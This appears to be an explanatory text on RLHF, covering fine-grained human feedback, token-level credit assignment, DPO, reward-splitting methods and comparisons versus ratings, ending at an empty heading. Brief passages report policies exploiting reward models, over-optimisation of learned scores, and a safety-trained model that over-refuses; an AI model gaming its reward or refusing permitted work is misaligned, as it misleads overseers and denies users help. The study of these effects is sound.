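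Workers agree more when they judge larger units of text. When two workers in Wu and colleagues' study marked the same answers, they rarely chose the same boundaries. But they agreed on whether a sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent 83% of the time. Roughly half of the sub-sentences in the training data had one of these problems, so random marking would have produced about 50% agreement. For whole sentences, they agreed on whether there was a factual error 92% of the time. The conditions were favourable, since the workers were the best 15 of about 70 applicants and could consult a human-written answer.

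The leading example of fine-grained feedback, by Wu and colleagues, is evidence against asking people about individual words. They gave rewards for sub-sentences, sentences and whole answers, but never for single words. They also discarded marks for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence that covered fewer than five words, because most of these carried little information or came from workers being very strict.

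Comparisons aren't especially reliable either, as the disagreements among Stiennon and colleagues' labellers showed. Wu and colleagues say their workers agreed more on every type of marking than on comparisons because errors were defined more concretely. Wu and colleagues give no agreement figure for the comparisons, but a reward model trained on those comparisons correctly predicted people's choices only 57% of the time, compared with 71% for the one trained on completeness.

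CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, found the reverse. Their annotators read two long answers to the same question, marked the passages they liked or disliked, and chose the better answer. Agreement on the choice was moderate, at 0.47, while agreement on exact spans was negligible. The instructions probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Wu and colleagues asked people to find every error of a few defined types, whereas CH-Wang and colleagues let annotators decide what to mark.

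CH-Wang and colleagues argue that a missing mark isn't disagreement, since an annotator might endorse somebody else's mark. That seems right, but it makes training harder because an unmarked word might be good or might have been overlooked. Zhang and colleagues' method raises the probability of every unmarked token before the first error, so it will reinforce any mistake the translator missed there. A second look can help. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports better reference annotations when someone revises an existing set of marks, though this means paying for another reading.

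### Reading takes most of the time

In practice, people asked to mark the good and bad words in a response mark only what stands out. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators marked about five passages per answer, and in Zhang and colleagues' data the errors covered between 11% and 14% of the tokens. If people had to label every token, a 500-token response would need 500 labels, while a comparison needs one verdict however long the responses are. That much extra work would be reason enough to use comparisons instead.

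The robot experiments of 2017 give an early hint about how much effort it takes to judge shorter pieces. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. In early tests, Christiano and colleagues found that cutting clips to less than one or two seconds did not significantly reduce the time people took to judge them, so a very short clip took nearly as much work and provided less information. On Atari games, longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context.

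This supports judging a medium-sized unit more than judging a complete one. Christiano and colleagues estimated that judging entire runs of behaviour, as some earlier researchers had done, would take about ten times as much human time per comparison. They also tested single frames only on simulated robots, and a frame is at best roughly equivalent to a word.

Wu and colleagues timed workers giving feedback on text. A worker took about six minutes to mark the errors in one answer, and about the same time to read four answers to the same question and compare all six pairs. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes. These figures seriously weaken the claim that finer labels take too long to collect. Marking still took about four times as long per answer as comparing, although the marking task also asked the worker to write a corrected version.

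CH-Wang and colleagues' figures are more favourable. Annotators took 419 seconds on average to read two answers and choose one, and 455 seconds, or 9% longer, when they also marked both answers. They marked about ten passages and ticked some 40 boxes giving their reasons, which they could hardly have done in 36 extra seconds unless they did most of it while reading. The passages averaged about 80 words, so these were not strictly word-level labels.

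Marking errors is also much faster than correcting them, which took Kreutzer and colleagues' participants about five times as long per sentence. When they could choose, they marked 62% of the sentences and corrected the rest, although most said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting.

Most of the work therefore seems to be reading and understanding the text. Someone who has already done that can point to a bad sentence fairly quickly. Marking takes much more careful work if the boundaries have to be exact, or if every unmarked word is supposed to be correct, so effort is a stronger objection in those cases.

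### Do models learn more from marks?

The result that looks most impressive used no human marks. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, using Perspective, an existing toxicity classifier, as the reward model. One version received a single reward at the end of the text, and another received a reward after every sentence. They sampled four continuations per prompt and took the highest toxicity score. This score averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The second version's text was also more fluent by an automatic measure.

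The reward for a sentence was the change in Perspective's score when that sentence was added. If $T(y_{\le j})$ is the toxicity of the first $j$ sentences of a text with $L$ sentences, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big[T(y_{\le j-1})-T(y_{\le j})\big]=T(y_{\le 0})-T(y_{\le L})$$

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the toxicity at the start, which the policy can't change, minus the toxicity of the complete text. The single reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the complete text, so the two totals differ only by an amount the policy can't affect. The improvement therefore came from rewards that arrived earlier and closer to the sentence responsible, without any extra judgement about what counts as toxic. This is a gain in credit assignment. There are other ways to compute rewards for individual tokens without human word labels.

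The question-answering experiment did use human marks. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Google's T5-large on 1,000 demonstrations, then collected marks and comparisons on its answers to about 2,800 further questions. They used the marks to build three reward models, for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. The policy trained with these reward models made fewer relevance and factual errors than one trained on comparisons. When people judged completeness, they preferred its answers 19.5% of the time and the other policy's 9.5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

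On overall quality, the difference nearly disappeared. People preferred the policy trained on marks in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on comparisons in 24.5%. That is 61 wins to 49 on 200 test questions, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. The result is still respectable for the marks, since the other policy was trained on this kind of overall judgement. But that policy's reward model was right only 57% of the time, so the policy was a weak baseline.

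With three reward models, someone also has to decide how much each should count. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the average answer grew from 75 to 110 tokens and became more factual and complete but less relevant. Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the source passages. Translation evaluators face the same problem, and MQM handles it with fixed weights. A major error counts 5, most minor errors count 1 and a minor punctuation error counts 0.1, so 50 minor punctuation errors count as much as one major error. In a comparison, the labeller weighs the faults against each other, so nobody has to specify the weights.

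The simplest proposal was to skip the reward model and train directly on the marks. Zhang and colleagues came close to testing it. They fine-tuned models with 602 million parameters using marks on competition entrants' translations, about 28,000 from English to German and 31,000 from Chinese to English. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on the same translations, and with DPO on pairs they ranked by adding up the marked errors.

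| Training method | English–German, MetricX | English–German, COMET | Chinese–English, MetricX | Chinese–English, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.20 | 0.429 | 4.94 | 0.066 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.57 | 0.481 | 4.25 | 0.255 |
| DPO on whole translations | 3.79 | 0.455 | 4.07 | 0.113 |
| Error marks | 2.94 | 0.507 | 4.09 | 0.277 |

Lower is better for MetricX and higher is better for COMET, another automatic measure. Training on error marks gave the best score in three of the four columns and practically tied with DPO in the other. Since the DPO pairs came from the same marks, this is quite a direct test of how much information is lost by judging only the whole text. However, the result depended on the training loss. Simply lowering the log probability of the marked spans gave a MetricX score of 3.48 on English–German instead of 2.94, probably because the logarithm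 has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the loss by making very unlikely errors even less likely.

The table is also limited evidence. No people judged the results, and MetricX had been trained on the same annotations. DPO did worse than plain imitation on English–German, so it may just have been a poor method for this data. When Zhang and colleagues added human translations, training on the marks scored 2.88 on that language pair. They got 2.95 by discarding every machine translation that contained an error and imitating the rest, which doesn't require knowing where the errors are.

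Kreutzer and colleagues also found that knowing which words were marked added little. Training on about 1,000 marked sentences raised their model's score from 42.7 to 44.2 on METEOR, an automatic measure on which higher is better. When they replaced the marks in each sentence with a single score based on the share of words marked, the model still reached 43.8. With marks placed at random, it reached 43.5. These were single sentences, so a single score discarded little information about where the marks were. It might discard more, and work less well, for a long answer.

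Direct training on marks is also limited because each mark applies to only one text. As the policy improves, it writes new text with new mistakes, and people have to mark that too. People can't mark text as fast as reinforcement learning produces it, so the developer needs a model to do the marking, and that model is a kind of reward model.

A model that marks good and bad words may be harder to build than one that scores whole texts. Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to mark errors in new translations, and its marks scored 19 out of 100 on a measure of character overlap with those of professionals. Kasner and colleagues found only moderate agreement between language models and people on three marking tasks, although the models made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers did. Some researchers use machine marks anyway. In *Text2Grad* (2025), GPT-4o picks out up to two good and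 two poor phrases in each summary.

CH-Wang and colleagues turn human marks into comparisons. An annotator marks the passages they dislike and gives reasons. The model then rewrites those passages one at a time, and each new version is paired with the one before it. Training uses these pairs as if a person had preferred the later version, much as in DPO. Each pair still compares whole responses, but the two differ mainly where the annotator objected.

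They tested this on an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Based on human judgements, the model trained on rewrites had a chess-style rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for one trained on ordinary comparisons, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. Training the model only to imitate the finished rewrites barely changed its rating, from 1383 to 1377.

The evidence is thin. The ratings come from 263 judgements on 40 prompts, and allowing for the margin of error, the gap could be anywhere from 4 to 247 points. The model trained on ordinary comparisons also had only 277 pairs, very few for that method. CH-Wang and colleagues don't know whether the procedure would improve a frontier model. An annotator who disliked a passage would also have to trust the model to fix it.

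### Marking steps in mathematics

Mathematics avoids several of these difficulties. A worked solution divides naturally into steps, and whether a step is correct has little to do with taste. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels from people who marked the steps of model-written solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. A reward model trained on these labels then chose among many attempts at each test problem. It picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller test that used the same solutions for both, with a large reward model supplying the labels instead of people.

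Later reasoning models did not generally follow this route. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, mainly by checking final answers automatically. It also tried reward models for individual steps, but gave them up because, in general reasoning, it was hard to define a step or tell whether an intermediate one was correct. DeepSeek also expected the model being trained to learn to exploit any reward model. Reasoning models often try an approach, notice that it fails and start again, so a labeller who marked down the failed attempt would discourage the search that led to the right answer.

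## How does one verdict teach the model which words to choose?

An automatic check or a reward model gives a whole response a single score, which doesn't show which tokens were responsible for it. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. The most basic reinforcement learning method gives every token in a response the same credit, and differences between tokens emerge only over many responses.

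### The same weight for every token

For a prompt $x$, the aim is to raise the average score of the responses that the policy writes:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

The sum covers every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{216}$ responses of 48 tokens, so nobody can compute it directly. The way round this is to rewrite its gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters. The score of a given response doesn't depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities change:

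$$\nabla J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The second step uses the fact that the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla\pi/\pi$. The result is an average over responses that the policy itself writes, so the developer can estimate it by sampling some. The log probability of a response is also the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, which gives

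$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The score multiplies the whole sum over tokens, so it scales every token's term equally. Each term is the one supervised fine-tuning would use if the response were a demonstration. In effect, training fine-tunes the policy on its own responses, weighted by their scores. A response that scores 2 gets twice the weight of one that scores 1, and training makes a response that scores −1 less likely.

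The formula never differentiates the score itself. A person, a program or a reward model could supply it.

### Four answers about a film

Suppose a user asks when a film came out, and the right answer is 1994. The policy writes 1994 or 1997 with equal probability, and half the time it adds "Hope that helps!" An answer scores +1 if the year is right and −1 if it is wrong, with or without the closing. The table shows each of the four possible answers. Each of the last two columns shows the score multiplied by +1 if the answer made that column's choice and by −1 if it made the opposite choice.

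| Answer | Score | Push towards 1994 | Push towards adding the closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, with closing | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1994, no closing | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1997, with closing | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1997, no closing | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | +4 | 0 |

In the first answer, the year and the closing get the same credit. Their credit differs only when added up across all the answers, because the closing appears as often with the wrong year as with the right one.

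Without the third answer, which has the wrong year and the closing, the push towards 1994 is +3 and the push towards the closing is +1. The policy will become more likely to write "Hope that helps!" even though the closing never affected a score.

This false credit shrinks relative to the true credit as the number of samples grows. In $n$ random answers, the push towards 1994 is $n$. The push towards the closing is a sum of $n$ random steps of +1 or −1, so its typical size is $\sqrt n$, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. The false credit is typically half as large as the true credit with four answers, 10% as large with 100, and 1% as large with 10,000. A real response involves many more than two choices, and each adds noise to the credit of the others.

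The reward model scores the samples because people can't score that many. At a minute each, the million summaries scored in Stiennon and colleagues' training would take one person about eight years of full-time work. People also couldn't score the samples in advance, because the policy changes during training and the gradient needs responses from the current version.

Fitting the reward model involves credit assignment too. If the answers that people preferred happened to end politely more often, the reward model may learn to reward politeness. Drawing more samples from the policy can't correct this, because the error is in the score itself. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 compared pairs of dialogue summaries. The criteria favoured concise summaries, but 61% of the preferred summaries were the longer of the pair. Ordinary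 RLHF on these comparisons made one model's summaries 10% longer and another's 12% longer.

### Subtracting a baseline

The Bradley–Terry loss fixes only the gaps between scores, so a reward model could give 11 to the right year and 9 to the wrong one instead of +1 and −1. Training would then push up every answer it sampled, including the wrong ones, and 1994 would become more likely only because it is pushed up slightly more. The credit would still average $n$, but the noise would be about ten times as large, so the same accuracy would take about 100 times as many samples.

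The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, such as the average score, before multiplying. This doesn't change the gradient on average. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so

$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

With a baseline of 10, the scores of 11 and 9 become +1 and −1 again.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for R1, calculates its baseline from the scores of several responses to the same prompt. As *OPPO* (2026) describes it, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token of that response.

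This kind of baseline can't separate the year from the closing. In the three-answer example, the average score is 1/3, so the scores become 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. The push towards the closing is then 4/3, slightly more than the 1 it received without a baseline.

### Predicting the score halfway through

To separate the two within a single answer, the developer needs to know how the expected score changed as the policy wrote. A value function provides this. It takes the prompt and the text so far, and predicts the average final score if the policy continues from there. Writing $V_t$ for the value before token $t$ and $V_{t+1}$ for the value after it, the ideal credit for the token is

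$$A_t=V_{t+1}-V_t$$

In the film example, the expected score is 0 before the year, +1 after "1994", and still +1 after "Hope that helps!" So the year gets a credit of 1 and the closing gets 0, without needing the other three answers. Over a whole response, the credits add up to $R-V_0$, where $R$ is the final score and $V_0$ is the expected score at the start. *OPPO* treats the problem as dividing this total among the tokens.

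These credits also handle faults that are hard for a person to mark. In "Portland, the capital of France", the value has already fallen before "France", so that word gets little of the blame. In "a blessing in disguise", "guise" also gets little of the blame because the value fell at "dis".

Nobody knows the true values, so PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict them from the sampled responses and their scores. Errors in these predictions lead to errors in credit, especially for early tokens, because PPO usually gives less weight to a result the further away it is and relies more on the critic's predictions. At a common setting, the weight is multiplied by 0.95 for each token of distance, so the final score has a direct weight of $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, for a token 100 places earlier.

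One alternative is to measure the value instead of predicting it. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), *VinePPO* stops at a point in the response, lets the policy finish the text several times, and averages the scores. It did better than PPO with a critic on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, but it requires a lot of computing. Generating nine continuations from each position in a 500-token response would mean 4,500 extra continuations to assign credit within that one response.

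### A charge for each changed token

The KL penalty already works token by token. Since the probability of a response is a product, the penalty is a sum:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

PPO charges each term at its own token and adds the reward model's score at the last one.

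Suppose false credit has raised the probability of the closing from 0.5 to 0.9. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.06 from the reward when the model starts the closing and adds 0.16 when it stops without it. If the closing brings no reward of its own, it is therefore at a disadvantage of 0.22, and training tends to undo the increase. But the penalty applies to useful changes as well. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the penalty contains no information about how to raise the reward model's score.

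### Learning directly from the pair

Direct preference optimisation does without the reward model, the sampling and the critic. Its derivation starts from the objective that PPO pursues, the score minus the KL penalty. The policy that maximises it has a known formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the score. In the film example with $\beta = 1$, it writes 1994 with probability 0.88 and still adds the closing half the time.

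Solving the formula for the score gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

so any score can be written in terms of the policy that is best for it. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and the $Z(x)$ terms, which nobody could compute, cancel. DPO puts the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ and minimises

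$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t})}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_{w,t})}-\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t})}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_{l,t})}\Big)$$

where $y_{w,t}$ and $y_{l,t}$ are the tokens of the preferred and the rejected response, each with its own preceding text as context. One comparison of whole responses has become a sum of log ratios, one for each token.

The gradient still gives every token in both responses the same weight, raising the log probability of each token in the preferred response and lowering that of each token in the rejected one. This weight is larger when the policy has the pair in the wrong order. The text that the two responses share helps to single out the words that differ. If one reads "The film came out in 1994" and the other "The film came out in 1997", the updates on the first five words cancel exactly, leaving a net update only on the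 year. The updates on a closing that appears in both answers only nearly cancel, because the text before it differs. Pairs that differ in only a few places therefore assign credit more precisely, which may be partly why CH-Wang and colleagues got good results from rewriting one passage at a time.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, make a stronger claim about the log ratios. The original derivation of DPO treats the complete response as a single choice. They derived the method again with each token as a separate choice, and found that for the best policy

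$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=r_t+V^*_{t+1}-V^*_t$$

where $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at token $t$, and $V^*$ is the value under the best policy, with the KL penalty included. When the only reward comes at the end, the ratio for every earlier token is simply the change in value. So a perfectly trained DPO model would provide the credits that PPO's critic tries to estimate. In the film example with $\beta$ at 1, the ratios give 1994 a credit of 0.57, 1997 a credit of −1.43, and the closing 0.

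Rafailov and colleagues also proved that DPO can represent any set of token rewards, apart from differences that affect neither the best policy nor the predicted preferences. However, they note that how close the learned credit comes to the true credit depends on the training data. The scores of all possible responses would determine the ratios completely, but the data might contain only two responses to a prompt.

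Rafailov and colleagues' direct evidence is a demonstration with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the Reddit summaries. They took a summary of a post about a job offer and changed the offer from 38k to 250k and the "entry level position" to a "management position". The log ratios identified both errors and stayed much the same on the other tokens. They call this a qualitative observation that needs a larger study.

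Rafailov and colleagues also used the ratios to search for better summaries. Keeping the five most promising partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by 10% to 15%. This suggests that the token scores contain useful information. When they kept more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell. They took this as a sign of over-optimisation, in which a learned score keeps rising after the responses stop getting better.

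DPO also often makes the preferred response less likely during training, though more slowly than the rejected one. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the drop is to be expected when the starting model has been fine-tuned on the preferred responses. The lost probability goes to other responses, which no one compared.

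### Dividing up the reward model's score

Developers who use PPO can also try to derive token credits from the reward model's internal computations. Chan and colleagues used its attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each token when it computes the score. They gave each token a share of the score in proportion to its weight. The shares add up to the original score, so splitting it doesn't change which policy has the highest expected total.

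As a control, Chan and colleagues divided the score equally among the tokens, a split that adds no information about which ones mattered. The table gives the average reward during training.

| Task | Whole score at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On the film reviews, attention clearly provided useful information, and training reached the level of ordinary RLHF in fewer than half as many steps. On summaries, the differences are within the margin of error. On dialogue, equal shares produced about 86% of the improvement, so most of the gain there must have come from getting some reward early, which makes the critic's task easier. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer, ordinary RLHF often broke down in training while equal shares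 stayed stable, though they hadn't searched widely for settings that might have prevented this.

An automated judge preferred the dialogue model trained with attention-based reward shares to the one trained with ordinary RLHF 69% of the time. That test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using attention rather than equal shares.

This method assumes that attention reflects contribution, and it can't separate good tokens from bad ones because attention weights are never negative. If an answer scores −1 because of a wrong year, a harmless closing also gets a negative reward. Chan and colleagues suggested attribution methods that distinguish good tokens from bad ones but need more computation. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, from October 2026, uses the reward model's gradients to assign credit to tokens.

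Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, allowed for both signs by running the reward model on the unfinished response after every token. A token's reward is the change in the score:

$$\tilde r_t=r(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y_{\le t-1})$$

When the rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, as they did when Wu and colleagues rewarded each sentence for its change in toxicity. The total is the final score minus the score of the bare prompt, which the policy can't affect. In Li and colleagues' example, the question is whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and the first word of the answer, "Yes", earns the largest reward.

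The formula resembles the ideal credit, but it uses the reward model's score instead of the value function, which predicts how the response will turn out. The reward model was trained on finished responses, so its score for half a sentence may not be sensible.

Li and colleagues tested the method on question answering and on Reddit summaries, with three starting models. It raised the reward model's score in all six cases. GPT-4 also compared the responses with those of the supervised model, and the table shows the method's wins minus its losses, in percentage points.

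| Task and starting model | PPO, score at the end | PPO, score divided by token |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA-7B | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Questions, LLaMA3-8B | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA-7B | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA3-8B | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 44.0 |

The gains are large in three cases and essentially zero in the other three. A method that helps PPO optimise a reward model can improve the responses only as far as the reward model is accurate.

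Attention shares did badly in the same experiments. On question answering with LLaMA-7B, they gave an average reward of −0.43, below plain PPO's 1.46. Yet Li and colleagues' own method still beat plain PPO when they added random noise to its token rewards while keeping the total fixed. Random errors average out over many samples, as false credit for the closing does, but systematic errors, such as attention on the wrong kind of word, don't.

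*TLCR* (2024) trains a new model to produce token rewards from existing comparisons. GPT-4 receives both responses and instructions to improve the rejected one with as few edits as possible. Tokens that GPT-4 removes count as bad, and tokens that it adds count as good. The new model learns to predict these labels, and its confidence, on a scale from −1 to 1, becomes the reward. This needs no new human labels, but it assumes that GPT-4 can identify why people preferred the other response. The method also doesn't require the sum of the token rewards to agree with the human verdict.

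Zhou and colleagues avoided the outside model. Their reward model learns to turn the rejected response into the preferred one and to leave the preferred one unchanged. During reinforcement learning, it rewrites the policy's response. The policy's tokens earn +1 if they match the rewrite from the beginning, and later tokens that differ from the reward model's prediction earn −1. The method treats the preferred response as a correction of the rejected one, which is doubtful when the two take different approaches.

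As a control, Zhou and colleagues added up the token rewards and gave the model the total at the end of the response. On dialogue summaries, a model with 7 billion parameters beat its starting version 54% of the time after ordinary RLHF, 78% with the total given at the end and 81% with each reward given at its token. Nearly all of that gain therefore came from a better reward model, not from where the rewards were placed. Placement mattered much more on a safety task, where the figures were 60%, 64% and 81%. The model trained with ordinary RLHF had also become far less helpful, which they attribute to a habit of refusing to answer. GPT-4 judged all these comparisons.

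### Does a single verdict require more data?

These methods try to recover information that the whole-response verdict seems to discard. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, learning from such verdicts doesn't take far more data than learning from a reward at every step.

The learner has a fixed set of recorded attempts, each with only its total reward. It fits a reward for every step so that the sums match the totals, and then proceeds as if it had observed those step rewards. The fitted step rewards can be wrong even when the totals match, because one step may be overrated and another underrated by the same amount. But such errors cancel only in attempts that contain both steps, so attempts that contain just one of them will reveal the mismatch.

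The film example shows this with three answers. Two of them give the year as 1994, one with the closing and one without, and both score +1. If the score is the sum of a part for the year and a part for the closing, the closing's part must be zero. The policy gradient gave the closing false credit on the same data. Jia and colleagues conclude more generally that any gap between the two kinds of feedback probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the data.

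Their bound on the error in a policy's estimated reward is

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\ \lesssim\ H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of attempts, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the policy $\pi$ is more likely than the recorded one to reach some situation and take some action there. With everything else fixed, ten times as many steps would call for up to a thousand times as many attempts. That is a lot, but much less than exponential growth.

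The coverage condition is a serious problem for language. The proof needs attempts that reach the same situation by different routes, as two games of chess can reach the same position. For a language model, the situation is all the text so far, so two answers that give different years never reach the same situation again, even if they end with the same closing. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing DPO, that $C$ then amounts to coverage of whole responses. If a new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to choose each token of some 500-token response, $C$ is at least $1.1^{500}$, or about $5\times10^{20}$. In practice, a neural network handles "Hope that helps!" in much the same way after either year, but $C$ does not reflect that.

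The number of comparisons needed to learn the scores also grows exponentially with the range of the scores. When one response is far better than the other, people choose it almost every time, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that collects its own attempts, which is closer to RLHF with PPO. They again found that rewards for whole attempts are almost as good as step rewards under a coverage condition, and they extended the result to comparisons. But whole-attempt rewards can be much worse even when attempts are short. In one family of two-step problems, the number of attempts needed with them grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities in the reward, while with step rewards it grows only with the square of that number.

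They also show that the standard RLHF approach of fitting a reward model first and then optimising against it can fail completely in the worst case, because the policy may never produce the responses that would reveal the reward model's mistakes. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and values together. Collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's responses, as Stiennon and colleagues did, is a practical way to reduce the risk.

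Theory also supports rewarding changes in predicted value. Jia and colleagues proved that training a policy on these changes has the same goal as training it on the original reward, even if the values come from a different policy. Rewarding the predicted value itself at each step can produce a worse policy, because it rewards the same expected success repeatedly.

In reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answer, recent work combines rewards for steps and outcomes. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that a check on the final answer is reliable but gives no direct information about the steps, while a learned model of step quality gives more information but can be biased, and the policy can learn to exploit it. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the mix of the two rewards on logic puzzles. Training with a reward for the final answer only made the model worse at abductive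 puzzles, which ask for an explanation of given facts. Moving a fifth of the reward to matching the correct steps was enough to fix this. However, this method requires known correct steps, which don't exist for a task like summarizing a Reddit post.

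## Why ask for a comparison instead of a score or a model answer?

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every response, and the Bradley–Terry model is used only to turn people's choices into those numbers. The developer could instead ask people for the numbers directly, which seems simpler. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers already rated summaries from 1 to 7 when evaluating the finished models, and a reward model could learn to predict such ratings. The developer could also pay the same people to write good answers for the model to imitate.

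### Scales that differ and drift

A rating depends on the labeller as well as the response. Suppose a strict labeller would give the worse of the two beach summaries a 3 and the better one a 4, while a lenient labeller would give them a 5 and a 6. If the strict labeller rates only the better summary and the lenient one rates only the worse, the worse summary gets the higher score, 5 to 4. If each labeller compared the two summaries instead, both would choose the better one.

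As a simple model, labeller $i$ gives a response of quality $q$ the rating

$$s=a_i+b_i\,q+\text{noise}$$

where $a_i$ is the labeller's generosity and $b_i$ is how much of the scale they use. When one person compares two responses, the difference is $b_i(q_1-q_2)$ plus noise. The generosity cancels, and $b_i$ changes the size of the difference but not its sign. Differences in taste don't cancel. If one labeller wants brevity and another wants detail, they disagree about $q$ itself.

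Labellers can also become stricter or more lenient over time. A labeller who sees better summaries every month may come to expect more, so a summary that earned a 5 in January might earn a 4 in June. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 robot study, describes the problem in Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay from his blog. He says his rating of an AI system's action would depend on what the system was capable of and what else it could have done. To encourage small improvements, he would have to give slightly different ratings to slightly different actions, and do so consistently.

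The developer can correct some of this by subtracting each labeller's average rating. But that takes many ratings per person, and if the June summaries really are better, subtracting the June average removes the improvement along with the drift.

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone worked out in 1927 how to build a scale from comparisons alone. His starting point was that the same thing doesn't always produce the same reaction. As *Uncertainty-oriented Order Learning for Facial Beauty Prediction* (2024) explains, he found that reactions vary with the person and the setting, usually in a bell curve. *Technical Report on Visual Quality Assessment for Frame Interpolation* (2019) describes the simplest version of his model, in which option $A$ has average quality $\mu_A$ and variance $\sigma_A^2$, and likewise for $B$. The chance that someone prefers $A$ is

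$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Working backwards turns choices into distances. If 69% of people prefer $A$, the averages are half a unit apart, and if 84% do, they are one unit apart. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function in place of $\Phi$. In both models, nobody has to say how much better $A$ is, because the amount of disagreement supplies that information.

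*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) provides some evidence that people are more reliable when they compare than when they rate. In its study of computer-generated gestures that accompany speech, participants agreed with each other more when they compared gestures than when they rated them. A comparison took 25 seconds on average, and a rating took 31. The two methods put the gestures in only moderately similar orders. *Comparative Separation* (2026) credits Thurstone with establishing that comparisons are more reliable, but his law is a way to convert choices into a scale, so it isn't evidence for that claim.

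Language models have similar trouble with scores when they act as judges. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that a model's ratings of the same response vary from run to run. On a scale of 1 to 10, the models often gave the better response in a pair more than 8 and the worse one only slightly less.

### Comparisons against perfect scores

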